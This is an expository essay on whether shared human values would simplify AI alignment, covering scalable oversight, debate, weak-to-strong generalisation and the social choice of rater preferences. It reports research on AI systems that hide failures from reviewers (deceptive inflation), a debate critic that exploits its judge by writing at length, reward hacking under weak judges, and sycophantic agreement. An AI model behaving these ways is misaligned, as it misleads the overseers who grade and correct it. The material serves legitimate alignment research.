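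Some of the variation comes from the choice of scoring cut-off, which has nothing to do with values. In *Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence*, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) graded one model's answers and got a misalignment rate of either 26.87% or 42%, depending on whether a score of exactly 30 counted. But changing the cut-off need not reverse a finding. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (Africa and Mani, 2026), which studied a different kind of training, misalignment fell in nearly every run at all five cut-offs the researchers tried.

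Full agreement on values would not change the models' answers, but it would make them easier to grade, because everyone would agree on which answers should count as misaligned. Researchers could then compare misalignment rates more directly, though they would still have to choose test questions and cut-offs.

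## Judging work that people cannot fully check

Agreeing on which answers are bad helps only if the people grading them can recognise the bad ones. A grader may not see everything a system did, or may see it all and not understand it. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of an AI assistant that writes a million lines of extremely complicated code. People couldn't reliably judge whether the code follows their instructions or is safe to run. If they all had the same values, they would all want safe code, but they would find the code just as hard to read.

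### When the reviewer sees only part of the work

Suppose a reviewer scores two systems on ten tasks each and gives a point for every task that seems to have gone well.

| System | Tasks completed | Failures | Failures she can see | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| B | 6 | 4 | 0 | 10 |

System A did more of what she wanted, but training on these scores would favour B. She would choose A if she knew what had happened, so her values are not at fault. A thousand reviewers who shared her values and saw only what she saw would also give B full marks.

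Being equally suspicious of both wouldn't help her. If she assumed that one in ten apparent successes was really a failure, she would lower A's score to 7.2 and B's to 9, and B would still score higher. She would have to know that B in particular tends to fail in ways she can't see.

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analyse this problem in general. Their model has one person with a fixed reward function, so disagreement plays no part. Let G be the true value of what a system did, and let G_obs be the person's estimate based on what she saw. Ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback treats her judgements as if she had seen everything, so it trains the system to maximise G_obs instead of G. Her estimate can be too high or too low, and the sizes of these errors are

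E⁺ = max(0, G_obs − G) and E⁻ = max(0, G − G_obs).

For system B, G is 6 and G_obs is 10, so E⁺ is 4. For A, both errors are zero. B looks better than A, and the reviewer overestimates it more. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation, though a system can meet their definition without intending to mislead anyone.

A system can also give up real value to keep a person from underestimating its work, which is called overjustification. For example, a PhD student who meets her adviser for an hour each week could explain last week's work in 15 minutes and spend the rest on what to do next. If she spends the whole hour on last week's work, her adviser will be better informed, but she will get less advice on what to do next.

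The paper's main theorem assumes that the same events always look the same to the person. If the policy that looks best to her isn't actually the best, and the best policy doesn't look best to her, then the first policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, compared with the second.

One possible remedy is to tell the learning algorithm what the reviewer can see and how she interprets it. In four toy experiments where ordinary training failed, this produced the best policy three times, although Lang and colleagues attributed one of those successes to luck. In the fourth, her feedback didn't contain enough information to show what she wanted. For real tasks, developers would also need to know what each reviewer believes about the things she can't see, and reviewers with identical values could still differ in those beliefs.

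The reviewer could also inspect a few tasks completely. If she did this for five of B's ten tasks, chosen at random, she would have about a 98% chance of finding at least one failure. But this only works if she can recognise a failure when she has all the evidence.

### Whether checking is easier than doing

Many proposals for supervising advanced AI assume that people can judge an answer more easily than they can produce it. This is often true. For example, someone who can't solve a sudoku can quickly check a finished one. Computer scientists make a similar distinction between P, the problems a computer can solve quickly, and NP, the problems whose answers it can check quickly. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) uses this distinction as an analogy for training AI. People can demonstrate some tasks, such as labelling a picture. They can't perform others, such as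 making an oddly shaped robot do a backflip, but they can tell whether the robot succeeded.

Other tasks are hard even to judge. If someone asks a system where to go on holiday and it answers "Alaska", they can check that Alaska is pleasant, but not whether another place would suit them better. Similarly, one security flaw proves that a program is unsafe, but a reviewer who finds none may have missed one. Irving and colleagues add that only a player about as strong as the Go program AlphaZero could judge one of its moves directly.

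Checking can also turn into doing the task again. A judge who finds a mistake in a mathematical argument doesn't yet know whether the final answer is wrong, because a faulty argument can reach the right answer. She may have to solve the problem herself to find out.

*Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) examined solutions to science problems that reached the answer by a shortcut instead of the analysis the problem was meant to test. AI judges tended to miss these shortcuts on problems they couldn't have solved themselves. Checking each step did not reliably catch them either, because a shortcut can consist entirely of correct steps. Only about 42% of the solutions that a step checker flagged actually used a shortcut.

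Checking work is easier than producing it for some tasks, but developers can't assume this holds for every task. Methods for judging work that people can't fully check unaided are called scalable oversight. In an early test, reported in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022), people could chat with an unreliable AI assistant while answering difficult questions. They did much better than either the assistant alone or people working without it.

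### Setting two systems against each other

Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a way to supervise systems that know more than their judge. It works as follows:

1. Two AI systems receive the same question, and each gives an answer.
2. They take turns making short statements.
3. A human judge decides which of them said the most true and useful things.
4. Training rewards the winner at the loser's expense.

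In the holiday example, suppose Alice answers "Alaska" and Bob answers "Bali". Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The traveller doesn't have to compare every destination, because each debater has a reason to point out what the other has left out.

For a debate with one statement each, let H(q, x, y) be 1 if the judge sides with Alice after hearing question q, her statement x and Bob's reply y. Alice can be sure of winning if

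∃x ∀y: H(q, x, y) = 1,

which means that she can say something to which Bob has no successful reply.

Longer debates can settle harder questions. Suppose Alice says how many prime numbers there are below 2³⁰ (about a billion), and the judge can only test one number at a time. Alice must also say how many of the primes are in the lower half of the range, which fixes her count for the upper half. If her total is wrong, at least one of these two counts is wrong, and Bob picks a wrong one. They then split that half in the same way. After 30 splits they disagree about a single number, which the judge can test.

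Irving and colleagues prove that a judge limited to quick calculations could settle any problem in PSPACE if both debaters play perfectly. PSPACE is a large class that includes many problems with no known quick way to check an answer. For human judges, they rely on the unproven claim that in a debate "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Their experiment used a simple image classifier as the judge, which saw only a few pixels of a handwritten digit. Its accuracy with six pixels rose from 59.4% to 88.9% when two agents argued by revealing pixels.

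### How well debate has worked

Debate has helped most when the judge lacked information that the debaters had. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) asked questions about short stories that only the debaters could read. The debaters could quote passages, and software confirmed that the quotations were real. The researchers compared debate with consultancy, in which a single AI adviser argues for one answer, right or wrong, and the judge asks it questions.

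| Judge | No help | One adviser | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| AI models | 48% | 54% | 76% |

More persuasive debaters made the judges more accurate, but more persuasive single advisers made them less accurate. This supports the claim about lying, at least where a debater can prove a point with a quotation.

A judge who has all the information may still lack the skill to use it. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested this with AI judges on nine tasks, including mathematics and logic. Debate beat consultancy on all of them. But when the judge had the same information as the debaters, debate had little or no advantage over letting the judge answer alone. Consultancy is also a weak baseline, because the adviser argues for the wrong answer half the time.

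These models are now old, but newer ones have also given mixed results. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), a strong model proposed a solution to a programming or logic problem, and a critic agreed or disagreed with it. The critic helped a weaker judge in three of five pairs of models, mainly by making the judge less likely to accept wrong solutions. In those three pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of repeating them. Neither was true in the other two pairs. Further rounds of argument made no measurable difference. Elasky and colleagues stress that five pairs are too few to establish a general rule.

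Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested people on little-known scientific and technological developments, with Claude Opus 4.5 as both debaters. About half of the participants started with a false belief about the topic. Reading a debate raised their accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, though guessing would have been right half the time. A single adviser had no significant effect. In a larger pool of participants who had read debates, those at least 85% confident were more reliable, with 75% accuracy, but they made only about 28% of the judgements.

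Debate did not consistently help AI judges in the same study. When the judges had no beliefs planted in advance, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that was not quite statistically significant. The accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%.

These studies tested finished models, whereas Irving and colleagues meant debate to be a way of training them. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model on mathematics problems with a weaker model as the judge. Without a critic, the judge's scores kept rising while the share of correct answers fell, as in the reward model experiments of Gao and colleagues. With a critic, accuracy stayed near its peak. The peak was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without debate and 77.3% when software checked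 the answers, so debate closed

(74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6) ≈ 45%

of the gap. The small gain at the peak probably matters less than the stability. Where nobody can check the answers, developers can't tell when accuracy has peaked, so they wouldn't know when to stop training.

This depended on limiting the length of the critic's statements. In early runs without a limit, the critic learned to win almost every time by writing at length, because the judge favoured long criticism. Kenton and colleagues think players trained with debate will probably learn to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them. They also warn that questions involving value judgements might be harder, since a judge may find it difficult to tell a persuasive argument from a sound one. Full agreement on values would help there by giving the judge a settled standard to apply, but it would not help her notice a subtle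 mathematical error.

Oversight gets harder as the gap in ability between the judge and the system widens. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels et al., 2025) measured how the outcomes of four oversight games depended on the players' abilities, rated on the Elo scale best known from chess. Against a system 400 points stronger than its overseer, oversight would succeed an estimated 51.7% of the time in debate and between 9.4% and 13.5% of the time in the other three games. All four rates fell further for stronger systems. These estimates come from simple games, so the exact numbers may not carry over to real work.

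### Learning more than the teacher knows

Debate tries to improve the judge's verdicts. Burns and colleagues asked instead whether a strong model could learn the right lesson from poor verdicts. They first trained a small model on correct answers and had it label new examples, mistakes included. They then trained a much larger model on those labels. Finally, they trained another copy of the large model on correct answers, to see how well it could have done. They measured success as the performance gap recovered:

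PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor).

If the small supervisor gets 60% right, the student 70% and the copy trained on correct answers 80%, the PGR is 0.5. A student that only copied its supervisor would score 0.

The student nearly always beat its supervisor, a result they call weak-to-strong generalisation. A large model has already learned a great deal in pre-training, so the labels may only need to show it which task to do. But the amount recovered varied widely:

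| Task | PGR with ordinary training | What helped |
|---|---|---|
| 22 sets of language questions | Over 20% even with very weak supervisors, and often over 50% for the largest students | Rewarding the student for confidence in its own answers, which raised the median from about 25% to nearly 80% for the widest gap |
| Chess puzzles | Near 0 with the weakest supervisors, and over 40% for some small gaps | Training a series of models of increasing size, each on the labels of the one before |
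| Predicting which chatbot answers people prefer | About 10%, and almost never over 20% | Extra training on unlabelled data |

Values don't affect which chess move is best, yet a weak supervisor still held the student back. Values did play a part in the other tasks, because some language questions concerned ethics and the chatbot data recorded human preferences. Students did worst on the preference data. Disagreement among the people who gave those preferences might be part of the reason, but the experiment didn't test this.

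The main danger is that the student learns its supervisor's mistakes. Random mistakes are hard to imitate, but the student can learn a consistent one as if it were part of the task. In the earlier example, the reviewer marks every invisible failure as a success. A strong model trained on her scores might learn what she wanted, or it might learn to predict the scores she would give. Burns and colleagues found that students often improved at first and then got worse as they fitted the supervisor's errors. Stopping training at the right moment helped, but the researchers could identify that moment only because they had the correct answers.

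They also point out that real oversight could be harder than their experiment. Future models will probably be good at predicting human judgements, which would make it easier for them to copy human errors. The large models in the experiment had also already read plenty of human-level answers, whereas nobody can supply superhuman ones.

Later work has found similar limits. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) gives a mathematical analysis in which the student's performance depends mainly on the supervisor's quality and the training objective. The training method tested in *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025) produced larger improvements when the two models were closer in size. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) reports experiments in which the supervisor labeled images corrupted in ways it hadn't trained on. The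 student ended up worse than the supervisor for 11 of 19 kinds of corruption.

### Whether more reviewers would help

Full agreement would make it easy to add reviewers. If each reviewer is right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority of three is right 78% of the time and a majority of seven 87%. But reviewers often make the same mistakes. Suppose n people score a piece of work, each with an error of variance σ², and ρ is the correlation between any two people's errors. The variance of the error in their average score is

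σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n).

Adding reviewers shrinks the second term but not the first. If ρ is 0.7, even a million reviewers would leave 70% of the variance. Adding reviewers also wouldn't remove an error they all make in the same direction, such as giving system B ten extra points.

AI judges on the same panel make highly correlated errors. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports correlations between 0.66 and 0.97 on one benchmark for panels of copies of one model. Mixing models from different developers did not make their errors independent. In *SLMJury* (2026), the best of ten three-judge panels was right 89.61% of the time, only 0.06 percentage points more than the best single judge.

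People seem to gain more from voting. When Carro and colleagues combined the judgements of people who had read debates, a majority vote was right 62.5% of the time, and a vote weighted by confidence 65.3%. Letting people discuss the question after the debate added nothing. Increasing the number of AI judges from three to seven made no significant difference. Discussion raised the accuracy of seven-judge panels that mixed several models from 58.3% to 64.3%, but did not help panels of seven copies of the same model. In those same-model panels, a judge in the minority was more likely to switch to the majority's answer when it was right than when it was wrong.

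Reviewers' range of knowledge matters more than their number. People with identical values could still know very different things, and their shared values would make that knowledge easier to use. A patient who can't assess an AI system's treatment plan could ask any doctor without wondering whether the doctor was protecting a hospital's budget. The doctor might be mistaken, but she would want the same outcome as the patient. This would help whenever at least one person understands the work. If nobody does, people would have to rely on other AI systems, and shared human values don't guarantee how those systems will behave.

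## Combining preferences that conflict

Developers rely on raters who want different things from the same chatbot, and they have to turn these conflicting judgements into one training objective. Combining several people's preferences into a single ranking or objective is called aggregation, and it would be trivial if everyone fully agreed. Some people think aggregation is the larger part of the alignment problem. If they are right, full agreement would remove most of the difficulty.

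### Three people without a common ranking

Suppose someone asks a chatbot for advice on a five-day fast. The chatbot could answer plainly, answer with a warning, or refuse. Three raters rank these replies as follows:

| Rater | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Plain answer | Warning | Refusal |
| Ben | Warning | Refusal | Plain answer |
| Chloe | Refusal | Plain answer | Warning |

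Chloe thinks the chatbot shouldn't give such advice, but if it does, she would rather it didn't lecture. Each rater's ranking is consistent, but if they vote, the plain answer beats the warning, the warning beats the refusal, and the refusal beats the plain answer, each by two votes to one. This is called a Condorcet cycle, after the eighteenth-century mathematician who described it.

A reward model can't represent the majority's view here. It gives each reply a number, and no three numbers satisfy

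r(plain) > r(warning) > r(refusal) > r(plain).

Voting in rounds would produce a winner, but the winner would depend on which two options the raters compared first. If they start with the plain answer and the warning, the refusal wins in the end. If they start with the warning and the refusal, the plain answer wins.

In 1951, the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no method of combining rankings avoids every problem of this kind. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, list the conditions he wanted a method to meet. With at least three options, they are:

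1. The method works for every possible set of individual rankings.
2. The group ranking is complete and transitive. It compares every pair of options, and if it puts A above B and B above C, it also puts A above C.
3. The group's ranking of A and B depends only on how individuals rank A and B, and not on where they put other options.
4. If everyone prefers A to B, the group ranking puts A above B.

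Arrow proved that only a dictatorship meets all four conditions. In a dictatorship, one person's preference for A over B always becomes the group's preference, whatever everyone else wants.

Majority voting fails the second condition, as the three raters show. Conitzer and colleagues say that the usual way to avoid dictatorship is to relax the third condition. Many methods do this, and they can give different results. In one of their examples, 23 people rank three options:

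| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 4 | A, B, C |
| 4 | A, C, B |
| 9 | B, C, A |
| 4 | C, A, B |
| 2 | C, B, A |

The Borda count gives an option two points for each first place and one for each second place. C wins with 25 points, ahead of B with 24 and A with 20. Instant runoff eliminates C, which has the fewest first places, and A then beats B by 12 votes to 11. A third method, ranked pairs, compares the options two at a time. The majority preferences form a cycle, so the method drops the one with the narrowest margin, A's victory over B, and B wins. Each option wins under one of the three methods, so someone has to choose which method to use.

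If everyone agreed, a method would only have to work when all the rankings are the same, not for every possible set of rankings. Majority voting would then meet the other three conditions, provided the shared ranking is complete. Much less agreement can also be enough. If Chloe preferred a warning to a plain answer, the warning would beat both other replies, even though the three raters would still have three different first choices.

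### What pooled comparisons add up to

Arrow's theorem applies to rankings, which don't show how strongly anyone prefers one option to another. If a developer knew how much each reply was worth to each person, she could choose the reply with the highest average value. But raters usually tell her only which of two replies they prefer.

The standard method pools these comparisons and discards the raters' names. It then gives each reply a score, assuming that a rater prefers reply a to reply b with probability

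e^r(a) / (e^r(a) + e^r(b)).

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, worked out what this does when raters differ. They prove that, with unlimited data and pairs chosen at random, the scores rank the replies by their Borda count. If p(a, b) is the share of comparisons in which a beats b, the Borda count of a is the average of p(a, b) over all n options b:

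BC(a) = (1/n) Σ_b p(a, b).

So a developer who pools comparisons is using a particular voting rule, whether or not she meant to choose one.

This rule can favour a reply that is much worse on average. Suppose raters belong to two groups:

| Group | Share of raters | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 60% | 1 | 0.9 |
| Second | 40% | 0 | 1 |

If everyone chooses the reply they value more, A wins 60% of the comparisons, so training favours A. But the average values are

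A: 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6

B: 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.94.

The first group would lose very little if B were chosen, but the second group would lose everything if A were chosen. If everyone belonged to the first group, A would win every comparison and also be the better reply.

More data would only confirm that A wins 60% of the time, and a better algorithm would not help either, because the same data can arise when a different reply is best. Suppose instead that the first group values A at 1 and B at 0, while the second values A at 0.9 and B at 1. A still wins 60% of the comparisons, but it is now better on average, by 0.96 to 0.4. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove in general that no deterministic algorithm can always recover the ranking by average value from such comparisons alone.

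The Borda count works better when the differences between raters act like random noise that is the same for every reply, because it then generally gives the same ranking as average value. It also gives less weight to extreme preferences, which was harmful in the example but could be useful if a few people had dangerous wishes. Average value is difficult to use too, because someone has to decide that 1 on Ana's scale means as much as 1 on Ben's.

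The Borda count can also reward dishonesty. A rater who wants A to win might rank its main rival below replies she likes less. People with identical values would have no reason to do this, since they would all want training to find the same reply.

### How much value pooling can lose

Real people make more mistakes when two options are close, and these mistakes contain information. Suppose a person who values two replies at u(x) and u(y) prefers x with probability

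σ(β(u(x) − u(y))), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^−t).

The number β measures how reliably people choose what they value more. In the original two-group example, if β is 5, the first group often picks B by mistake but the second group almost never picks A. A then wins only about 38% of the comparisons, and training favours B, the better reply on average. A wins most comparisons only when β is above about 16, so careless raters would produce a better result here than careful ones.

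Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, use this model of noisy choices to study how much value a training method can lose. They define its distortion as

(highest possible average value) / (average value the method achieves),

taking the worst case over all possible groups of users. They prove that if each user makes only one comparison, and there are many replies to choose from, no method can guarantee a distortion below

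(β/2) × (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β).

For β = 5, this is about 2.5, so in the worst case users get about 40% of the value they could have had.

The proof uses a small group with a strong preference. Suppose about 5% of users value one special reply at 1 and everything else at 0, while the other 95% value it at 0 and everything else at 0.02. With β = 5, the two groups' preferences can offset each other so that every reply wins half its comparisons against every other. Averaged over all users, the special reply is worth about 0.048 and each of the others 0.019, but the pooled data can't be used to identify it.

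Some methods do worse than this limit. If training can change a model without restriction, the distortion of reinforcement learning from human feedback is at most the square of the limit, or about 6.4 for β = 5. In practice, developers usually keep the model close to its starting point, and the distortion can then grow exponentially with β. It can be even larger if the pairs that raters compare are chosen in certain lopsided ways. A newer method, Nash learning from human feedback, looks for a mix of replies that no other permitted mix would beat in a vote, and its distortion never exceeds the limit. So part of the loss comes from the choice of method, which developers can change, and part from having only comparisons to work with.

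If all users have the same values and the developer collects many comparisons of each pair of replies, she can recover how much they value each reply, apart from a constant. She can then choose the best reply, which gives a distortion of 1, meaning no loss. People who rank all gambles the same way come close to having the same values, because their utilities are the same apart from the choice of scale.

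This may be the clearest result on what full agreement would achieve, but the model leaves out most of the problems that would remain. Gölz and colleagues consider one request at a time and set aside how a system generalises between requests. They also assume that users' choices reflect how good the replies really are for them. In the reward model experiments of Gao and colleagues, the proxies failed even though a single judge made every comparison. The bounds from Gölz and colleagues are also worst cases, so they don't show how much disagreement about values worsens the result of a typical training run.

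### Shared values in different circumstances

Pooling preferences can go wrong even when people agree. In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, a company builds a chatbot to help American students apply to college and asks them which replies they find helpful. Most of its customers come from high-income families, so they prefer other content to information about the Pell Grant, financial aid for low-income students. The chatbot learns to mention the grant less often. This slightly improves its replies for most students but badly hurts the ones who need the money.

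The students may share the same values and still answer differently. A rich student might strongly believe that poorer students should hear about the grant and still truthfully say that the information didn't help her. The company would have to ask students which reply would be best for everyone who might ask the question, or let the chatbot take a student's income into account.

Siththaranjan and colleagues call such missing information "hidden context". It includes anything that affects people's judgements but isn't in the reward model's input. The rater's identity is one example, but a single rater's judgements can also depend on hidden context, such as the day of the week or the instructions she received.

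Researchers tested the effect of the instructions given to raters, using comparisons that Anthropic had collected. Raters had chosen the more helpful and honest reply in half of the comparisons and the more harmless reply in the other half. The researchers trained reward models on each half and on both together, then tested them on jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful reply.

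| Training data | Preferred the harmful reply | Correctly identified the more helpful reply |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The combined model favoured the harmful reply in a quarter of cases, partly because helpfulness could outweigh harmlessness. Raters with identical values would have produced a similar conflict if they had followed these two sets of instructions.

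Siththaranjan and colleagues reduced the problem with a reward model that predicts a range of possible scores for each reply instead of a single score. The range was wider where the data conflicted. Judging replies by the bottom of this range cut the rate of harmful choices to 13.4% in their best version, with little loss of accuracy on helpfulness. The method did not require information about which instructions a rater had followed.

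### The case that disagreement is the larger problem

In *AI alignment with humans… but with which humans?*, the psychologist Geoffrey Miller (2022) argues that researchers have underestimated conflicts between people. He observes that they usually imagine either a single user or all of humanity, united by a wish to survive, but that most systems will serve groups in between. A household robot might have to deal with two parents, an impulsive teenager, a toddler and a grandparent with Alzheimer's disease, and it can't please everyone all the time. If humans aren't aligned with each other, he argues, it will be very hard to align any AI system with "humans in general".

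Even if developers knew how to align the robot with any one member of the family, they would still have to decide what it should do when the teenager and the grandparent want different things. Better training couldn't settle this, just as no amount of data could settle the choice between A and B. Someone who thinks disagreement is the larger problem can therefore argue that technical solutions exist, at least in principle, for technical failures but not for conflicts of interest.

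One reader of Miller's post replied that the world could improve in ways that would please almost everyone, such as by saving a person dying of cancer. Another pointed out that nobody wants an AI that tortures everyone to death. Miller answered that people disagree even about extending life, and that plenty of groups advocate human extinction. But he also wrote that people agree fairly strongly on some values, such as the relative seriousness of murder, assault and theft. So the amount of conflict depends heavily on what a system has to decide. This supports the argument from undisputed goals, which requires only that nearly everybody want a few of the same things.

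People also have long experience with conflicts like the family's, but nobody has had to build a servant's motives from scratch before. A human butler would face the same demands and would probably find a tolerable compromise. The comparison with a butler is less reassuring if the servant is very powerful, because its compromises would matter more and be harder to reverse.

Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) think that alignment research often depends on the doubtful assumption that rational people with enough time and information would eventually agree on one ethics. Their paper, *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt*, calls this the Axiom of Rational Convergence. Their main example of an idea that relies on it is coherent extrapolated volition, the target that Yudkowsky and Soares favour.

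Leibo and colleagues propose treating disagreement as permanent. For example, some people think fairness means equal shares, while others think it means help according to need, reward for effort or respect for rank. These differences often survive education and discussion. In their view, societies hold together without shared values, through courts, legislatures, customs and habits of compromise. They argue that AI systems should follow the norms of the setting they are in, that communities should be able to adapt them, and that no single authority should govern them all. They would ask "How can we live together?" instead of how to align AI with human values.

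There is strong evidence that disagreement persists among real people, but it is less informative about what they would think under ideal conditions, which nobody has observed. Leibo and colleagues acknowledge that they are choosing an assumption rather than proving it. They also accept that there will always be a "specification gap" between what people want and the simplified objective that developers give a machine, and they ask how to stop this gap from destabilising society. Their argument therefore doesn't imply that alignment would be easy if everyone agreed, since people with identical values would have a specification gap too. They would also need some of the same institutions, such as a rule about which side of the road to drive on.

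Conitzer and colleagues are more optimistic about combining preferences. They argue that developers should use social choice theory, the study of how groups make decisions, to choose who gives feedback, in what form, and how to combine it. For example, a developer could consult a representative assembly of citizens instead of whichever raters are available. If people disagree about a controversial question, the chatbot could give a short list of answers chosen to represent their views, or vary its answers. On this view, Arrow's theorem is a reason to choose a method carefully, since developers have to use some method. Consulting a wider range of people may also help with questions of fact, even if everyone shared the same values, because a more varied group is less likely to miss something important.

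A list of answers doesn't guarantee that any user will hear an opposing view. Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka (2026), in *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair*, point out that chatbots tend to agree with whoever is talking to them. A system might express every view across its conversations while only repeating each user's opinion to them. The researchers want chatbots to point out disagreement and to change their position only for good reasons. Their evidence is a small test of two models, but it suggests that combining preferences well during training may not be enough.

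Others would focus on finding a fair procedure. Gabriel argued in 2020 that the central challenge for theorists is to find fair principles that people can endorse despite their different moral beliefs, rather than to discover the true ones. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), a survey of work that applies voting theory to human feedback, describes the aim in similar terms. In *A Matter of Principle?*, Gabriel and Geoffrey Keeling later developed the idea, arguing that a system should follow principles that come out of fair processes. They think that two common targets, following human intentions and being helpful, honest and harmless, give too little guidance when a system affects many people in many settings, and that neither has the right kind of justification.

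Großmann finds using a fair process to combine values more plausible than assuming that one set of values is correct, but he objects that it only moves the problem, because people now have to agree on what makes a process fair. He is right, but the approach may still be worthwhile, since people who disagree about an election often accept the way it was run. If everyone shared the same values, nobody would need a fair process to combine them, but the complaint about missing guidance would still apply. Even people who would all recognise the better outcome can't tell from "helpful, honest and harmless" what to do when an honest answer is harmful.

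These arguments make a good case that disagreement is a serious problem that better engineering alone can't remove, but they don't establish that it is a larger problem than the technical one. Every proposed solution produces some target, whether a voting result, a set of local norms or a list of fair principles, and developers would still have to build a system that reliably conforms to it. How much conflict they must resolve also depends on the system. A chatbot can give a teenager and a grandparent different answers, but a system that allocates donated kidneys has to make one decision for everyone, and people whose interests conflict may fight over who controls it.

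### How much disagreement between raters is about values

The people whose judgements are used to train AI often disagree. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined two collections of these judgements, mostly about replies to real users' requests. In MultiPref, four people compared each of about 10,000 pairs of replies. In HelpSteer2, three to five people scored the replies in each of about 12,000 pairs. Raters disagreed about which reply was better in 39% of the MultiPref pairs and 24% of the HelpSteer2 pairs, not counting cases where nobody had more than a slight preference. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, agreement was 0.27 in MultiPref and 0.39 in HelpSteer2.

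The researchers then read samples of the disputed pairs and recorded the likely causes. A pair could have several causes, so the percentages add up to more than 100. The last column is a rough guide to whether each cause involves values.

| Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 | Mainly a matter of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear request | 20% | 22% | Interpretation |
| Length of the reply | 38% | 44% | Taste |
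| Formatting | 20% | 32% | Taste |
| Creative style | 14% | 22% | Taste |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% | The reader's background |
| Refusal on safety grounds | 16% | 0% | Values and beliefs about risk |
| Refusing or complying | 5% | 4% | Values and beliefs about risk |
| Different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% | Values and tone |
| Refusal for lack of ability | 4% | 4% | Facts |
| Errors in the reply | 14% | 24% | Noticing and weighing mistakes |

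Taste was the most common cause of disagreement. One rater preferred a 53-word reply about whether to give someone a gold or silver necklace, while another preferred a 356-word reply. Unclear requests also caused many disagreements. When a user told the chatbot to pretend to be a server running PostgreSQL, a database program, one reply described the software and the other imitated its command prompt, and both were reasonable readings of the request.

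At most 41% of the disputed MultiPref pairs, or about 16% of all pairs, involved a likely difference in values, even if the three relevant causes never overlapped. The same calculation for HelpSteer2 gives 4% of disputed pairs, or about 1% of all pairs. These figures are rough because the samples were small and some of these cases were probably disagreements about risk or tone. Even so, full agreement on values would probably remove only a minority of the disagreement in this kind of data.

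People who shared the same values would still have different tastes. They could all agree that Ana should get short replies and Ben long ones. But if a developer asked Ana and Ben which reply they liked better, they would disagree, and pooling their answers would produce a chatbot that suited only one of them. Zhang, Wang and colleagues found that standard reward models favoured one reply about as strongly when raters disagreed as when they agreed. Like Siththaranjan and colleagues, they got better results with a model that learned a range of scores for each reply.

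Researchers cannot always separate the causes of disagreement. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a review of research on disagreement between raters, divides the sources into the material, the design of the task and the raters, and notes that these can interact. For example, people from different groups may consistently read an ambiguous sentence differently. That would look like a difference in values but might disappear if the sentence were clearer.

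How often people disagree about values is also a poor measure of how much those disagreements matter. Most requests to a chatbot are about recipes, homework or code. A system that advised governments on war or decided who received medical treatment would encounter conflicts over values much more often, and one such decision could matter more than thousands of disputes over formatting. The data show that raters mostly disagree about things other than values, but they don't show that conflicts over values are minor.

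### When readers interpret the same principles differently

Developers can avoid some of these disputes by writing down what they want. But Razeghi (2026) argues in *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* that general principles don't determine how they apply in particular cases. He cites findings that in a substantial share of preference data, the written principles conflict or don't favour either reply. *Mind the Gap* (2026) notes that this gives raters and training algorithms considerable discretion over how replies are ranked.

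Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, used AI models to write more than 300,000 requests, each bringing two reasonable values into conflict. In one, a user wants a paragraph telling a company's board that moving to the cloud will definitely halve its IT costs, with no caveats. A chatbot can do exactly what the user asks or protect the company from a bad decision. The researchers gave the requests to twelve models from four developers, and in more than 70,000 cases the replies differed substantially across most of the models.

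They also tested five OpenAI models against OpenAI's document on how its models should behave. Where the models' replies differed most, all five broke its rules in 9.7% of cases, compared with 0.7% where they differed least. If five quite different replies all break the rules, the rules may be at fault, because two contradictory principles leave no acceptable reply. On closer reading, the researchers found contradictions and ambiguous passages in the rules.

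Three AI models judged whether replies followed the document. Each pair of judges agreed only about 70% of the time, and agreement among all three was 0.42 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to the judges interpreting the principles differently.

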